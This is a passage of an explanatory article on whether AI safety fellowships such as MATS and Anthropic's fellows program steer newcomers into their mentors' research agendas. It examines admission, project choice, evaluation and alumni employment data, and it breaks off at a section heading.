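# Research organizations steering trainees into their own agendas

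## What does it mean for a research organization to steer its trainees?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many researchers enter the field through fellowships, which are funded programs, usually about three months long, in which a newcomer works on a research project under an established researcher, the mentor. The mentor often proposes the project or at least helps shape it. Since 2022, some people in the field have worried that this arrangement steers newcomers into research that mentors already do, and that the field tries fewer approaches as a result. Program organizers have mostly answered that working with a mentor is the quickest way to learn.

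Thomas Larsen's career is a useful example. He describes part of it in a testimonial on *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the home page of MATS, a large fellowship in Berkeley and London. He writes that without the program he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism "because I liked math". Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn about a world too complex for it to model fully. Instead, he joined MATS in summer 2022 under the alignment researcher John Wentworth and returned that winter under Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. He then continued his fellowship work at MIRI and later left to found an advocacy organization.

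This counts as steering only if Larsen would have worked on something else without his hosts and what he moved to was their idea. Larsen himself says the first is true. He adds that he had no view of his own about which parts of the problem mattered, and he regards the change as a gain. The second is less certain, because a trainee can pursue his own idea under a mentor, and Larsen doesn't make clear whose idea he took to MIRI.

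Two other people on the same page trained under the same mentor, Evan Hubinger, but took different paths. Johannes Treutlein describes MATS as a matchmaker that got him into Hubinger's projects. He co-wrote a paper on which Hubinger was a lead author, began a PhD, and in 2024 joined Anthropic, the AI company where Hubinger works. If he wanted to join those projects before he applied, as his wording suggests, the program let him do what he already preferred. Jesse Hoogland became interested during the fellowship in how AI systems develop during training. He helped start a separate line of research on that question, called developmental interpretability, and now directs an organization that pursues it. MATS chose these testimonials to promote itself, so they are evidence that such paths exist, but not of how common each one is.

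### Terms

An *agenda* is a continuing line of research, such as developmental interpretability, with its own framing of the problem, methods and open questions. The *host* is the organization or mentor a trainee works under. A *mentor-led program* admits trainees to work with a particular mentor, usually on that mentor's agenda. *Steering* means that a host, intentionally or not, causes trainees to work on its agenda when they would otherwise have chosen another.

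Whether an organization steered a trainee depends on what the trainee would otherwise have done, which nobody observes, so the closest substitute is to ask. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (2024) reports how fellows completed a sentence about what they would have done that winter if MATS did not exist. Alignment research without a mentor made up 24% of answers, and alignment research with some other mentor made up 13%. A job at a technology company outside alignment accounted for 21%, and classes for another 13%. Someone who would have been writing commercial software had no rival agenda to be drawn away from, so the program recruited that person into the field rather than steered them, although the mentor's agenda still gained a worker.

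Agreement between trainee and host can also have two sources. A *selection effect* is agreement that existed before the program, because like-minded people applied and the host admitted them. A *training effect* is agreement that the program caused. Suppose a mentor takes ten trainees, and a year later eight of them share the mentor's view of which problems matter. If six of the eight held that view when they applied, selection accounts for six and training for at most two. An observer who knows only the trainees' later views cannot tell this from a case where the mentor persuaded all eight.

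*Deference* means adopting a mentor's judgment without examining the reasons for it. A trainee who checks the mentor's arguments and finds them good shows a training effect without deference. An organization can also steer trainees without changing their minds. For example, a fellow may accept an assigned project for the stipend and the publication while thinking the whole approach is mistaken.

### Three claims that critics run together

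Few people dispute that trainees work on the host's agenda during the program. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which ran MATS in its early years, wrote in its 2022 call for applicants that it generally preferred mentees to spend the first few months working on an established mentor's agenda rather than their own. An observer who finds fellows working on their mentors' projects in such a program learns only that it is running as designed.

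*Persistence* is the share of trainees still working on the host's agenda at a stated time after the program. Career statistics usually don't measure this. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but that figure includes both people who stayed on their mentor's agenda and people who left it for a competing one.

The claim that the field becomes narrower needs further evidence even if the other two claims are true. Suppose twenty newcomers would all have chosen the same fashionable agenda, but a program places them with twenty mentors who each have a different one. The program has steered nearly all of them, and the field is broader as a result, even if they all stay in those agendas for good. A field can also narrow without steering if its newcomers already want to work on the same thing.

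### Who picks the research question

Some laboratories train people to work on the laboratory's own priorities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its 2026 call for fellows that they spend four months on empirical questions in line with the company's research priorities. Anthropic researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with a mentor, so the fellows' choice is largely limited to ideas the company has proposed. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025.

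MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) matches applicants with mentors from many organizations, including Anthropic. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort, the program's largest, and 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. Mentors, alone or in groups, run "streams", each built around a shared agenda. Applicants rank the streams, mentors rank the applicants, and the organizers match them using both rankings.

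At MATS, who picks the research question depends on the stream. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks set the project direction and leave fellows freedom over tactics. In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some out and state their preferences. From the second week, each fellow works on an assigned project, and the person who pitched it is the main decision-maker. A biosecurity mentor in the same cohort offers "wide latitude", including for ideas he has not thought of, as long as he agrees to the project. Some mentors explain why they keep control. Arthur Conmy, who leads an interpretability stream (research on the internal workings of AI models), told summer applicants that he finds it "somewhat easier" to steer projects than to teach someone from scratch to execute fast. A general claim about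 what MATS does to its trainees may therefore not hold for every stream.

AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program, divides the host's role among many small teams. Its 11th edition, which ran from January to April 2026, listed 27 public projects on its home page and asked participants to commit ten hours a week. According to its invitation to leads, people with a project idea and some research experience apply to be project leads, the organizers choose among them, and each lead then selects a team. The lead picks the question before the team exists, so participants choose only which team to apply to. Since a lead need not be a senior researcher, a newcomer may learn an agenda that hardly anyone else holds.

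The PIBBSS Fellowship, run by Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS), looks for researchers trained in other disciplines, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology or philosophy. It plans a cohort of about 20 for its program in Cape Town from November 2026, and reports over 73 alumni since 2022. Applicants do not need a project in mind. They develop a proposal over several rounds of interviews, during which the organizers also match them with a mentor. The research question is supposed to connect the fellow's discipline to AI safety. How much the mentor's own agenda determines the project will vary by mentor.

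Students in a taught course don't have to pick a research question, but whoever writes the syllabus decides which problems beginners meet first and whose framing they learn. Iliad's *Announcement* for 2026 describes separate programs for teaching and research. The Iliad Intensive consists of coursework meant as a broad introduction to technical alignment, while the Iliad Fellowship, run jointly with PrincInt, offers three months of mentored research.

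### The two interests of a host

An organization that does research and trains people has an interest in both enlarging the field, wherever its trainees end up, and staffing its own work. SERI stated both interests in 2022. It wanted to support many agendas, so that they would not all fail for the same reason, and to develop researchers who could pursue original ones. It also expected trainees to directly help mentors as research assistants, and described the program as "mentor-centered".

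Research organizations have a staffing interest in steering trainees because mentors' time is scarce. In a MATS survey of mentors for its winter 2023–24 cohort, 95% said that taking on an additional trainee would slow progress on their own projects. A mentor makes up some of that lost progress when the trainee works on the mentor's research. The benefits of mentoring that mentors named most often included both helping new researchers and "advancing my particular projects", but a trainee with an unrelated idea can offer only the first.

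Hiring also gives organizations a reason to steer trainees. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organizations lack senior people who can supervise junior ones. A former fellow who already knows the host's methods should need less supervision than a stranger, which makes a fellowship an attractive place to recruit. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company full-time to work on safety. That figure is weak evidence of steering, because many of those fellows may have applied hoping to work there, a job at a large company does not fix a person's agenda, and most fellows did not join.

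The two interests often agree, since a fellow who learns to run good experiments on the mentor's project can run them elsewhere, but they conflict in particular decisions. A mentor may have to choose between an applicant who shares the agenda and can start at once and a more capable one who doubts its premises. MATS leaves that choice largely to mentors, reasoning that they are the best judges of who will contribute to their projects. That criterion is sensible for staffing but incomplete for building a field. Halfway through the program, a fellow may conclude that the project rests on a bad assumption and want to move to a subject the mentor cannot supervise. When the program ends, a strong fellow may be most useful in a competing group.

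In a matching program, different people hold these interests. Mentors have projects to staff, while the organizers are responsible for the whole cohort and can decide whom to accept as a mentor. MATS, for example, received applications from 115 prospective mentors for summer 2025 and ran the cohort with 57. A laboratory that runs its own fellowship has no outside organizers in this role. Even in a matching program, the organizers have limited leverage because they depend on mentors' goodwill, and SERI's original terms allowed a mentor to leave at any time.

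### How the complaint developed

Adam Shimi, then a researcher at the alignment company Conjecture, made the best-known version of this complaint in 2022. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he described SERI MATS as an "accelerated PhD" that produced more researchers for established agendas, and argued that trainees absorb their mentors' way of seeing the problem along with the skills. He applied the same label to the latest AI Safety Camp, in which he had taken part, and thought that AGI Safety Fundamentals, a popular taught course, was strongly shaped by the assumptions of its designer, Richard Ngo. Shimi had a stake in the argument because he was announcing his own program, Refine, which would ask newcomers for new ideas.

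His description fit the program that summer. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, more than four fellows per mentor, so a newcomer had few agendas to choose from. By summer 2026 there were 1.2 fellows per mentor. The number of agendas has probably grown more slowly than the number of mentors, because many mentors now share a stream.

In 2023 MATS responded to several criticisms of rapid growth in the field, including that fellows might defer to their mentors and fail to analyze important assumptions. MATS called the concerns real and important, and listed the steps it was taking. The worry about deference differs from Shimi's. If deferential fellows were spread evenly over twenty agendas, the field would have plenty of variety but few people able to judge which agendas deserved to continue.

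In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS acknowledged that it "might unintentionally steer" the composition of the AI safety field by backing too many mentors with one style of research. It had about 60 fellows at the time and estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers. On this account, the organizers steer the field through their choice of mentors, even if no mentor pressures anyone.

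Later that year John Wentworth, who had mentored at MATS, also complained in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the field had narrowed, but he gave a different cause. He imagines two newcomers who enter MATS or AI Safety Camp. One takes up a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. The other picks an easier problem, has something to show after a few months, and keeps his motivation and funding. As this repeats, the field fills with people working on tractable problems, whatever their mentors wanted. Wentworth mostly blames recruitment through effective altruism university clubs, which he thinks brings in students without the technical depth to make headway on the hard problems. One reviewer replied that much of what he criticizes is sound prioritization, and that he is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. MATS's own figures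 partly support the reviewer, since 58% of the winter 2023–24 cohort held or were pursuing a master's degree or a doctorate. That is still well short of what Wentworth asks for, which is roughly the level of a postdoctoral physicist.

By 2026, programs were presenting the variety of their research as a merit. AI Safety Camp told donors to its 12th edition that it contributes to the field's "epistemic diversity" by supporting neglected directions, and promised to examine research assumptions more rigorously when people apply. MATS lists more than a dozen agendas that its fellows "have helped develop". These include developmental interpretability, which grew out of Hoogland's interests, and conditioning predictive models, the subject of Treutlein's paper with Hubinger. "Helped develop" can mean either starting an agenda or assisting with a mentor's, and the complaint about steering concerns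 that difference.

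## How does a newcomer end up working on the host's agenda?

A physics graduate might apply to MATS hoping to predict how large groups of AI systems will behave. She plans to use statistical physics, which explains how large numbers of simple parts act together. A year later, she has written a paper on a mentor's topic and has a job offer from the mentor's team. This can happen without anyone pressuring her, because at most steps the mentor's agenda is slightly easier to choose than her own idea.

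### Application and admission

MATS organizes each stream around a research agenda, so she has to choose among agendas before she can propose a question. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions* for winter 2027, the closest comparison is applying to PhD supervisors. Two streams that MATS offered for autumn 2026 each fit half of her idea. In one, the mentor builds mathematical theories of how neural networks learn and wants people who know statistical physics. In the other, the AI Village, researchers let AI agents work together on real-world goals and study what they do. Either mentor might accept her question, but she will probably get further by presenting it as an extension of the mentor's existing work. However, she may apply to any number of streams within the tracks where she passes the first round, and her ranking of them counts in the final match, so she can put the most open-minded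 mentor first.

For its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS chose the mentors first and then admitted trainees to the mentors' specifications, mainly because it trusted mentors to judge applicants. Funding also mattered, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, because the size of the cohort depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. MATS admitted 15% of 429 applicants, and the rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. The mentors covered ten agendas in total, so an applicant whose idea fit none of them had to impress a mentor who wanted help with something else.

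Mentors generally screened applicants with demanding questions, often from their own fields. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in his field. David Dalrymple, who works on mathematical proofs of AI safety, asked them to give and justify their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system (a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance). The physicist might enjoy Dalrymple's question, but few people without an interest in interpretability would spend ten hours on Nanda's. Jessica Rumbelow's question required less commitment to a field. She asked what someone could discover about a model's learning by choosing inputs and reading the outputs.

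Nanda's stream had a further selection round, in which he took 30 people into a five-week remote training phase and passed ten of them on to the main program. For the first three weeks, they attended lectures on interpretability techniques, watched Nanda do research and read papers in groups. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, and he chose whom to pass on mainly by the sprint results. The successful pairs continued their sprint projects, so they had settled on an interpretability question before the main program began.

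The other twenty had also spent five weeks learning Nanda's field. Some people in their position have another way to stay in it, because Arthur Conmy told applicants to MATS in 2026 that he would interview people from the sprint whom Nanda does not get to work with. A trial period can also help people leave. Nanda's trainees held a group discussion on whether this kind of research is useful. Jay Bailey, who went through an earlier round and was not selected, wrote that it helped him understand whether he wanted to pursue the field long term.

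With this much filtering, trainees and mentors will often agree before the program starts. In the discussion of the winter retrospective, Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's executive directors, said he had the impression, based on anecdote, that fellows would prefer to continue on their current agenda. He suggested that the "large selection pressure" they had faced to work on it might be enough to explain why. Selection tasks can also train people a little, because ten hours on a problem may be enough to develop an interest in it.

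General tests reduce this kind of sorting. For streams that run machine-learning experiments, MATS paid an outside company to test applicants' programming, a skill useful on many agendas. 40% of the fellows whom mentors accepted had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. But MATS could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so the mentors first read the applications and chose whom to test.

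### The choice of project

In the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors most often "shaped" a fellow's project, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. A team at New York University let fellows propose a project as long as it matched a mentor's interests. Mentors' autumn 2026 statements, on MATS pages for empirical research and in MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting*, show how much the rules still differ.

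| Stream, autumn 2026 | Where the project comes from | Room for the fellow's own idea |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: monitoring AI systems and stress-testing safety methods | The mentor's list | Fellows should not expect to work on their own idea |
| Google DeepMind: AI control (keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they try to) | The mentor proposes about five projects | Yes, if the idea is promising, well explained and fits the mentor's interests |
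| Redwood Research: AI control | Mentors assign projects by default | Fellows may pitch ideas |
| Black-box monitoring (detecting a deceptive AI system from its behavior alone) | Everyone works on parts of one project | Freedom over daily decisions and direction within the project |
| Gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence as AI takes over their roles) | Mentors offer three starting points | Applicants may propose their own, but mentors must approve it |

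The physicist may pitch her own idea, but she is less likely to end up working on it than on a mentor's project. A mentor's project usually comes with a defined question and some idea of the first experiment. She has to produce an equally convincing plan soon after she starts, and the mentor will compare it with projects he may have thought about for months. Applicants to the disempowerment stream start planning earlier, because they either sharpen one of the mentors' proposals or write their own while they apply. The mentors there expect the best work to come from self-directed fellows with their own research taste, but they may ask a fellow to change a project that moves outside the mentors' area.

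### What a trainee costs the mentor

Mentors also have a reason to propose their own projects even if they aren't trying to win trainees over to their agenda, because mentoring can slow their own research. In the winter 2023–24 survey, nearly all mentors expected an additional trainee to slow their own research. For 74%, mentoring took time from the same projects they pursued outside MATS.

According to the fellows, the median mentor spent two hours a week communicating with each of them, or about 20 hours over the ten-week program. Suppose the physicist's mentor needs ten hours of reading before he can judge her idea about groups of AI systems. He has to take those hours either from her supervision, which would halve it, or from his own research. He has already done the reading for a project on his own agenda, so she would get useful criticism from the first week and her results may help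 him. They can both prefer his project even if neither thinks his agenda is more important. If she would otherwise have worked on her own idea, he has steered her without either of them intending it.

The survey supports the premise of this argument better than its conclusion. MATS had only 23 mentors that winter, and it asked them what another trainee would cost, not how they would weigh a trainee's idea against their own. A project from the host can also lie outside the host's main work. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a mentor, said he had made progress on ideas that he thought important but had not had time for. A busy mentor may also leave a trainee alone instead of directing her. One fellow whose mentor was barely involved called this "great for intellectual freedom and exploration", but wished for more help.

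Many fewer mentors reported advancing their specific agenda than had expected to, and this was the largest gap between expected and reported benefits. MATS mainly blamed the high expectations of first-time mentors, who made up 16 of the 23, and the limits of a ten-week program. A disappointed mentor might propose smaller projects closer to his own work next time, or he might stop counting on the help and give fellows more freedom. Nobody has reported which response is more common.

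### When the host is a laboratory

Anthropic openly runs its fellowship to advance its own research priorities. It launched the program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, with the first cohort due in March 2025. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that supporting newcomers could speed up progress towards "our AI safety priorities" and that developing safe AI also required "a diversity of perspectives".

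Anthropic looks for variety when it admits fellows, but steers them toward its own priorities when they choose a project. It encouraged candidates who were new to AI safety to apply, and successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. In the pilot, Anthropic planned for mentors to lead projects in selected areas. According to its latest announcement, for the cohort starting in January 2027, its own researchers still pitch the ideas. A physicist may find a new way to answer one of Anthropic's questions, but she has little opportunity to add a question of her own.

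A newcomer has a wide choice of subjects. Anthropic's mentors now cover a wider range of areas than before, from security to model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. She also chooses a track before she meets a mentor. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for engineering students, lists five tracks, including AI safety, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

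Fellows' work can directly benefit Anthropic. One fellow developed a method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic describes this work as a key part of its protections for deploying models at its third safety level. Other work is as useful to outsiders as it is to Anthropic. Fellows developed a method for tracing some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer and released it publicly, so researchers with other agendas can use it.

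Funding for computing gives newcomers another reason to accept a laboratory's questions. Anthropic provides fellows with about $15,000 a month for computing, nearly twice the $8,000 that MATS offered for autumn 2026. A newcomer who needs to run expensive experiments would struggle to raise either amount alone. Anthropic announces its priorities in advance, so many applicants presumably share them already and don't need steering. But it does steer applicants who come for the computing, the mentors or the chance of a job and would otherwise have worked on a different agenda.

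OpenAI announced a fellowship on somewhat different terms in April 2026. The pilot is scheduled to run from September 2026 to February 2027, and OpenAI (2026) says it will support "independent" research by external researchers. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, and the priority areas include ethics, privacy-preserving methods and the oversight of AI agents, though applicants may propose work outside the list. Fellows may work remotely or at Constellation, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers. They have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, which makes them less useful for the company's internal work and gives it less reason to steer them. Their independence depends more on who proposes the projects, which OpenAI did not specify in its announcement. The program is too new for anyone to know what its fellows will choose to work on.

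### Daily work and inherited assumptions

Once the physicist has a project, she spends most of her time on it. The mentor of the black-box monitoring stream recommends that fellows work full-time on their project, with no side projects, because he thinks they learn most that way. In the Google DeepMind stream with a fixed list, fellows work in teams of two or three with regular deadlines, so a fellow who changes direction also leaves teammates with less help.

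MATS gave the winter 2023–24 cohort some time to think about other approaches. It held seven weekly discussions on questions such as how to prioritize AI safety research. The median fellow attended four, and more than half of the fellows would have preferred fewer. One said the discussions became much harder to fit in as deadlines approached. Most fellows also met regularly with research managers on the MATS staff, and one said her manager gave her space to question what she was working on.

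If the physicist has only put her idea aside for lack of time, she can return to it later. Adam Shimi suggested a more lasting effect in a 2022 essay for Conjecture. He thought trainees adopt their mentors' "ontological commitments", meaning assumptions about what the problem consists of. For example, a trainee in interpretability may learn to treat dangerous AI as a problem of reading what is inside a network. A trainee in AI control may learn to assume a system is hostile and to ask how people could still use it safely. After months of either, the physicist might come to think mostly about single systems, and her question about large groups of them might no longer seem central to her.

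None of the existing approaches seemed sufficient to Shimi, so he wanted many more people to attack the problem from different angles. He focused on conceptual researchers, who clarify the problem and propose solutions, because he saw them as the main source of new approaches. Almost every attempt to train such people relied on mentoring by researchers already in the field. He argued that this early training made it hard for newcomers to explore a vastly different approach.

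Shimi could observe that the programs relied on mentors, since their designs were public and he had taken part in one. Trainees probably also absorb some assumptions, since a newcomer who questioned everything would learn very little. But Shimi only conjectured about how deep those assumptions go and whether they later prevent people from thinking of something different. He did not describe a trainee who had tried and failed to change approach, or compare mentored researchers with self-taught ones. Jesse Hoogland helped start a separate agenda after training under Evan Hubinger, and by winter 2023–24 he was a MATS mentor himself. His case shows that trainees can leave a mentor's approach, but it does not contradict Shimi's claim that leaving is hard.

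Shimi named two other obstacles, either of which could explain why so few newcomers develop new approaches. Many people wrongly believe that they must first master the existing literature, mathematics and philosophy, or machine learning, and people who start on their own get almost no feedback. A trainee with a clear alternative in mind might therefore stay on the mentor's agenda because nobody would comment on her own idea. In that case she needs someone to read her work, and avoiding early mentorship would not help her.

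In winter 2023–24, MATS fellows rated themselves out of ten at the start and end of the program. Their average rating for understanding the agendas of major alignment organizations rose by 1.93 points, compared with 1.53 for technical skill in their own research direction. Working under one mentor apparently did not stop them from learning about other approaches. But these are self-ratings without a comparison group, and a person may understand existing agendas well without being able to come up with a new one. A better test would be to ask applicants how they see the problem before the program and again a year later, and to compare the fellows' answers with those of applicants who narrowly missed admission.

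### Evaluation, extension and the job offer

Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, mentors evaluated their fellows, including how strongly they believed MATS or grantmakers should support each fellow's further research. MATS acknowledged that this gives fellows a reason to hide problems from their mentors. If the physicist decides the project rests on a weak assumption, she has to tell the person whose recommendation she needs. Mentors were generous, giving an average rating of 8.1 out of 10 for continued support, but a fellow worried about her rating may not know that.

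Fellows also had to submit a research plan at about that time, explaining which danger their project addressed, how the work would reduce it and what they would do next. Ten MATS alumni graded the plans, so people other than the mentor judged the reasoning. Writing the plan makes a trainee think about whether the project matters, but by then she has only about five weeks left, which is little time to start again if she concludes that it doesn't. She can also write a good defense of an assigned project without believing it.

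The need to publish gives the newcomer another reason to stay. At the end of the program, over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. That share had fallen since the start of the program, whereas it had risen during the previous summer's program. MATS took this as a sign that fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. Concentrating on a publishable project helps a fellow's career, and when the project came from the mentor, the resulting paper also adds to the mentor's agenda.

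Many fellows then apply for an extension. In winter 2023–24, MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the research plan and whether the fellow had obtained independent funding. The funder, typically the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, gave a second opinion from outside the program. MATS had accepted 36 of 50 applicants when it published its report. For winter 2027, MATS arranges the funding itself and asks for a strong research project and the mentor's endorsement. The extension now lasts 6 to 12 months instead of about four, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of applicants. The new funding arrangement spares fellows a grant application but also gives the mentor's approval more weight.

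The physicist could ask to spend the extension on her original idea. MATS intended the extension to give fellows gradually more autonomy, and a mentor who respects her work may well agree. But by then the strongest project she can show is the one she has just spent ten weeks on.

When the physicist looks for a job, most of her record is in the mentor's field. Kidd pointed out that MATS lets senior safety researchers observe fellows' work for up to six and a half months before offering them a job. Vanessa Kosoy, a returning mentor, reported that through an earlier cohort she "got a researcher hired to work on my research agenda". Other employers can compete for the physicist too. MATS held a career fair with 12 organizations that winter, and the median fellow made five professional connections during the program. The physicist can show any employer a paper, a reference and skills from the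 mentor's project, but no results on her original question.

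## Do trainees stay with the agenda they were trained in?

If the physicist takes the job on her mentor's team, she will probably keep working on his agenda for a while. To learn how many fellows do the same, someone would have to record which agenda each one works on a year or more after the program. Several organizations have published how many of their alumni work in AI safety or joined a particular employer, but these figures can't show whether anyone stayed on the host's agenda.

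### Published figures on alumni

MATS has published the most about what its alumni go on to do. In 2025 it told applicants that 80% of the alumni who graduated before that year worked on AI safety or security. It now gives the 75% figure mentioned earlier. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis, reports the results of a survey MATS ran of its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers nine fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS. BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows people who took a taught course, and Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organizers commissioned, follows the camp's participants.

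| Source | People covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | MATS's own count | 80% in AI safety or security |
| *Where do MATS alumni go?* | 123 alumni, third quarter of 2025 | Opt-in survey on employer, publications and funding | Most at an AI safety organization |
| *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | Over 600 participants and alumni | The author read their profiles | Around 80% still in AI safety (preliminary) |
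| Anthropic | Fellows from past cohorts | Anthropic's own count | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety |
| BlueDot | 342 people accepted onto the course | Applications, online profiles and a survey in January 2024 | 18 in AI safety at the start, 123 at the follow-up |
| Arb Research | AI Safety Camp participants | Survey and tracking | 5–10% plausibly become AI safety researchers |

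The MATS survey is the most detailed of these sources, but it has serious weaknesses. MATS said in 2025 that it had had over 450 participants, so the 123 who answered were at most about a quarter of them. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. Of the 106 answers it breaks down by cohort, 33 came from people whose latest cohort was the summer 2025 program or its extension. These people had only just finished or were still at MATS when it sent the survey, so their answers could not yet show what fellows do a year or two later.

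The employer figures are also hard to use. According to the text, between 50% and somewhat over 80% of respondents in each cohort work at an AI safety organization, but the table gives 83% to 100%. For the latest extension cohort, the table lists 94% at an AI safety organization and 100% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI systems), which is possible only if the categories overlap.

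Even complete employment records would not show whether trainees stayed with the agenda they were trained in. Joseph Bloom trained under Neel Nanda and now leads work on model transparency, including interpretability, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Jay Bailey went through Nanda's remote training and also worked at the institute, but his stated experience is in evaluating advanced language models. Bloom has stayed much closer to what Nanda taught, although the records would list the same employer for both.

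A trainee can also stay with a host while the agenda changes. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in 2024 that he would have liked several researchers' work on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason, to continue at MIRI. One of them, the MATS alumnus Peter Barnett, was by then exploring technical governance there because MIRI had changed its priorities. Someone who tracked only employers would record Barnett as having stayed and miss his change of agenda.

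### When hosts hire their own trainees

Anthropic's 35% is the clearest published figure for the share of its own trainees that a host hires. The company says it has helped many more fellows move into full-time safety work elsewhere. It does not say how many of the fellows it hired joined their mentor's team, or how many still worked on their fellowship topic a year later.

There is no published rate for how often MATS fellows stay with the agenda they trained in, but there are individual cases, like the researcher hired to work on Vanessa Kosoy's agenda. Nina Panickssery trained under Evan Hubinger in summer 2023, joined Anthropic, where Hubinger works, and has since mentored MATS fellows herself. Such hiring may vary a lot between programs. The number of fellows who saw funding as an obstacle to their careers rose during the winter 2023–24 program, after falling during the previous summer's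 program. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* suggests that this may be because fewer mentors hired their fellows straight after the program.

These cases are consistent with steering, but selection could explain them just as well. In the 2025 survey, 21 alumni said MATS had led to a reference from their mentor. Such a reference probably helps most with people who know the mentor's field, so even a fellow with doubts about that field would find it easier to stay in it.

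### Where a cohort's interests come from

The best-known argument about this began with a career fair in winter 2023–24. Before the fair, 23 fellows told MATS which organizations they wanted to meet, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, found this striking. He suspected that most fellows could do more good at government institutes, independent evaluators or new organizations, and asked whether something in MATS's culture explained the result.

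Kidd answered that the fellows were following their research. In the cohort, 44% worked on interpretability and 17% on oversight or control, subjects on which the big companies have leading teams. Only 18% worked on evaluations and demonstrations of what AI systems can do, 8% on agent foundations and 3% on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified.

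Akash thought this raised the same question again, because MATS had chosen the mentors and the fellows. He considered the cohort's interests "a function of the program and its selection process". He also thought that people want to join the labs because they like the research there, and that wanting to join leads them to take up that research. As evidence that a program can choose differently, he pointed to the ERA fellowship, where two thirds of fellows would work on governance or technical governance.

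Kidd replied that MATS had tried to add governance research but could not find enough mentors. It approached seven people for summer 2023, and only one was interested. For the next summer and winter programs it approached 25, and seven expressed interest. He also said that MATS mostly attracts people who were heading for technical careers anyway.

Both can be right. MATS did not create the shortage of governance mentors, but it chose to run the program with mostly technical mentors, which gave people interested in governance less reason to apply. Akash's argument also doesn't depend on mentors persuading anyone. If MATS admits 28 people who already want to do interpretability, it has shaped the cohort through selection without steering any of them.

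Some evidence suggests that mentors and applicants agree on research priorities before they meet. MATS compared the applicants for its summer 2024 program with the mentors who had expressed interest. Both groups put research on understanding existing models first, then research on controlling AI systems or getting AI to help solve the problem, and theory last. These categories are broad, so two people who agree on them may still disagree about agendas. The applicants had probably also read some of the mentors' work, so a mentor can influence people who never join the program.

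MATS's scoring of applicants in 2026 also favored prior agreement. For streams that run machine-learning experiments, half of an applicant's score came from research skills. MATS multiplied this half by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two equally good researchers would both score 8 out of 10 for research skills, the one with distant experience gets 4.8 and ends up 1.6 points behind on the total score. About 600 top scorers went on to the stage where mentors ranked them. Experience is not the same as conviction, and the multiplier is reasonable if mentors need help quickly, but the multiplier lets in more people who were already working near the mentor's agenda.

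Both findings fit Kidd's suggestion, also made in that discussion, that selection may be enough to explain why fellows want to continue their agenda.

Nanda defended the fellows' interest in the labs, though he said that working at Google DeepMind made him biased. He assumed that fellows wanted to stay in the field they had trained in, which in his experience was "often but not always true". He has mentored many fellows, so his impression deserves some weight, but it is informal and is about fields rather than agendas. Interpretability includes many agendas, so a fellow could drop Nanda's approach completely and still work in the field.

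### Why persistence alone cannot show a training effect

A high retention rate doesn't by itself show that a program shapes its trainees. If 70 of 100 trainees still work on a fellowship's agenda two years later, but so do 55 of 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place, then most of the trainees would probably have worked on it anyway, and the program accounts for at most about 15 of the 70. The true number may be lower, because the mentors presumably admitted the people who were keenest on the agenda. It could be higher only if something else, such as a similar program elsewhere, had pushed the rejected applicants towards the agenda.

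Even a real difference of 15 would not mean that the program had steered 15 people. What matters is where they would have been otherwise. Suppose the two groups look like this after two years:

| Work after two years (invented numbers) | Trainees | Narrowly rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The host's agenda | 70 | 55 |
| Another AI safety agenda | 22 | 25 |
| Outside AI safety | 8 | 20 |

The host's agenda has gained 15 people, a net 12 from outside AI safety and a net 3 from other agendas, so this program would mostly be recruiting people into the field. If the whole gain had come from other agendas, persistence would still be 70%, but the critics would have a much better case.

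Chance also affects the measured difference. With 100 people in each group, a difference of 15 points has a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 28 points, so the data would be consistent with anything from almost no training effect to a very large one.

### Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed out

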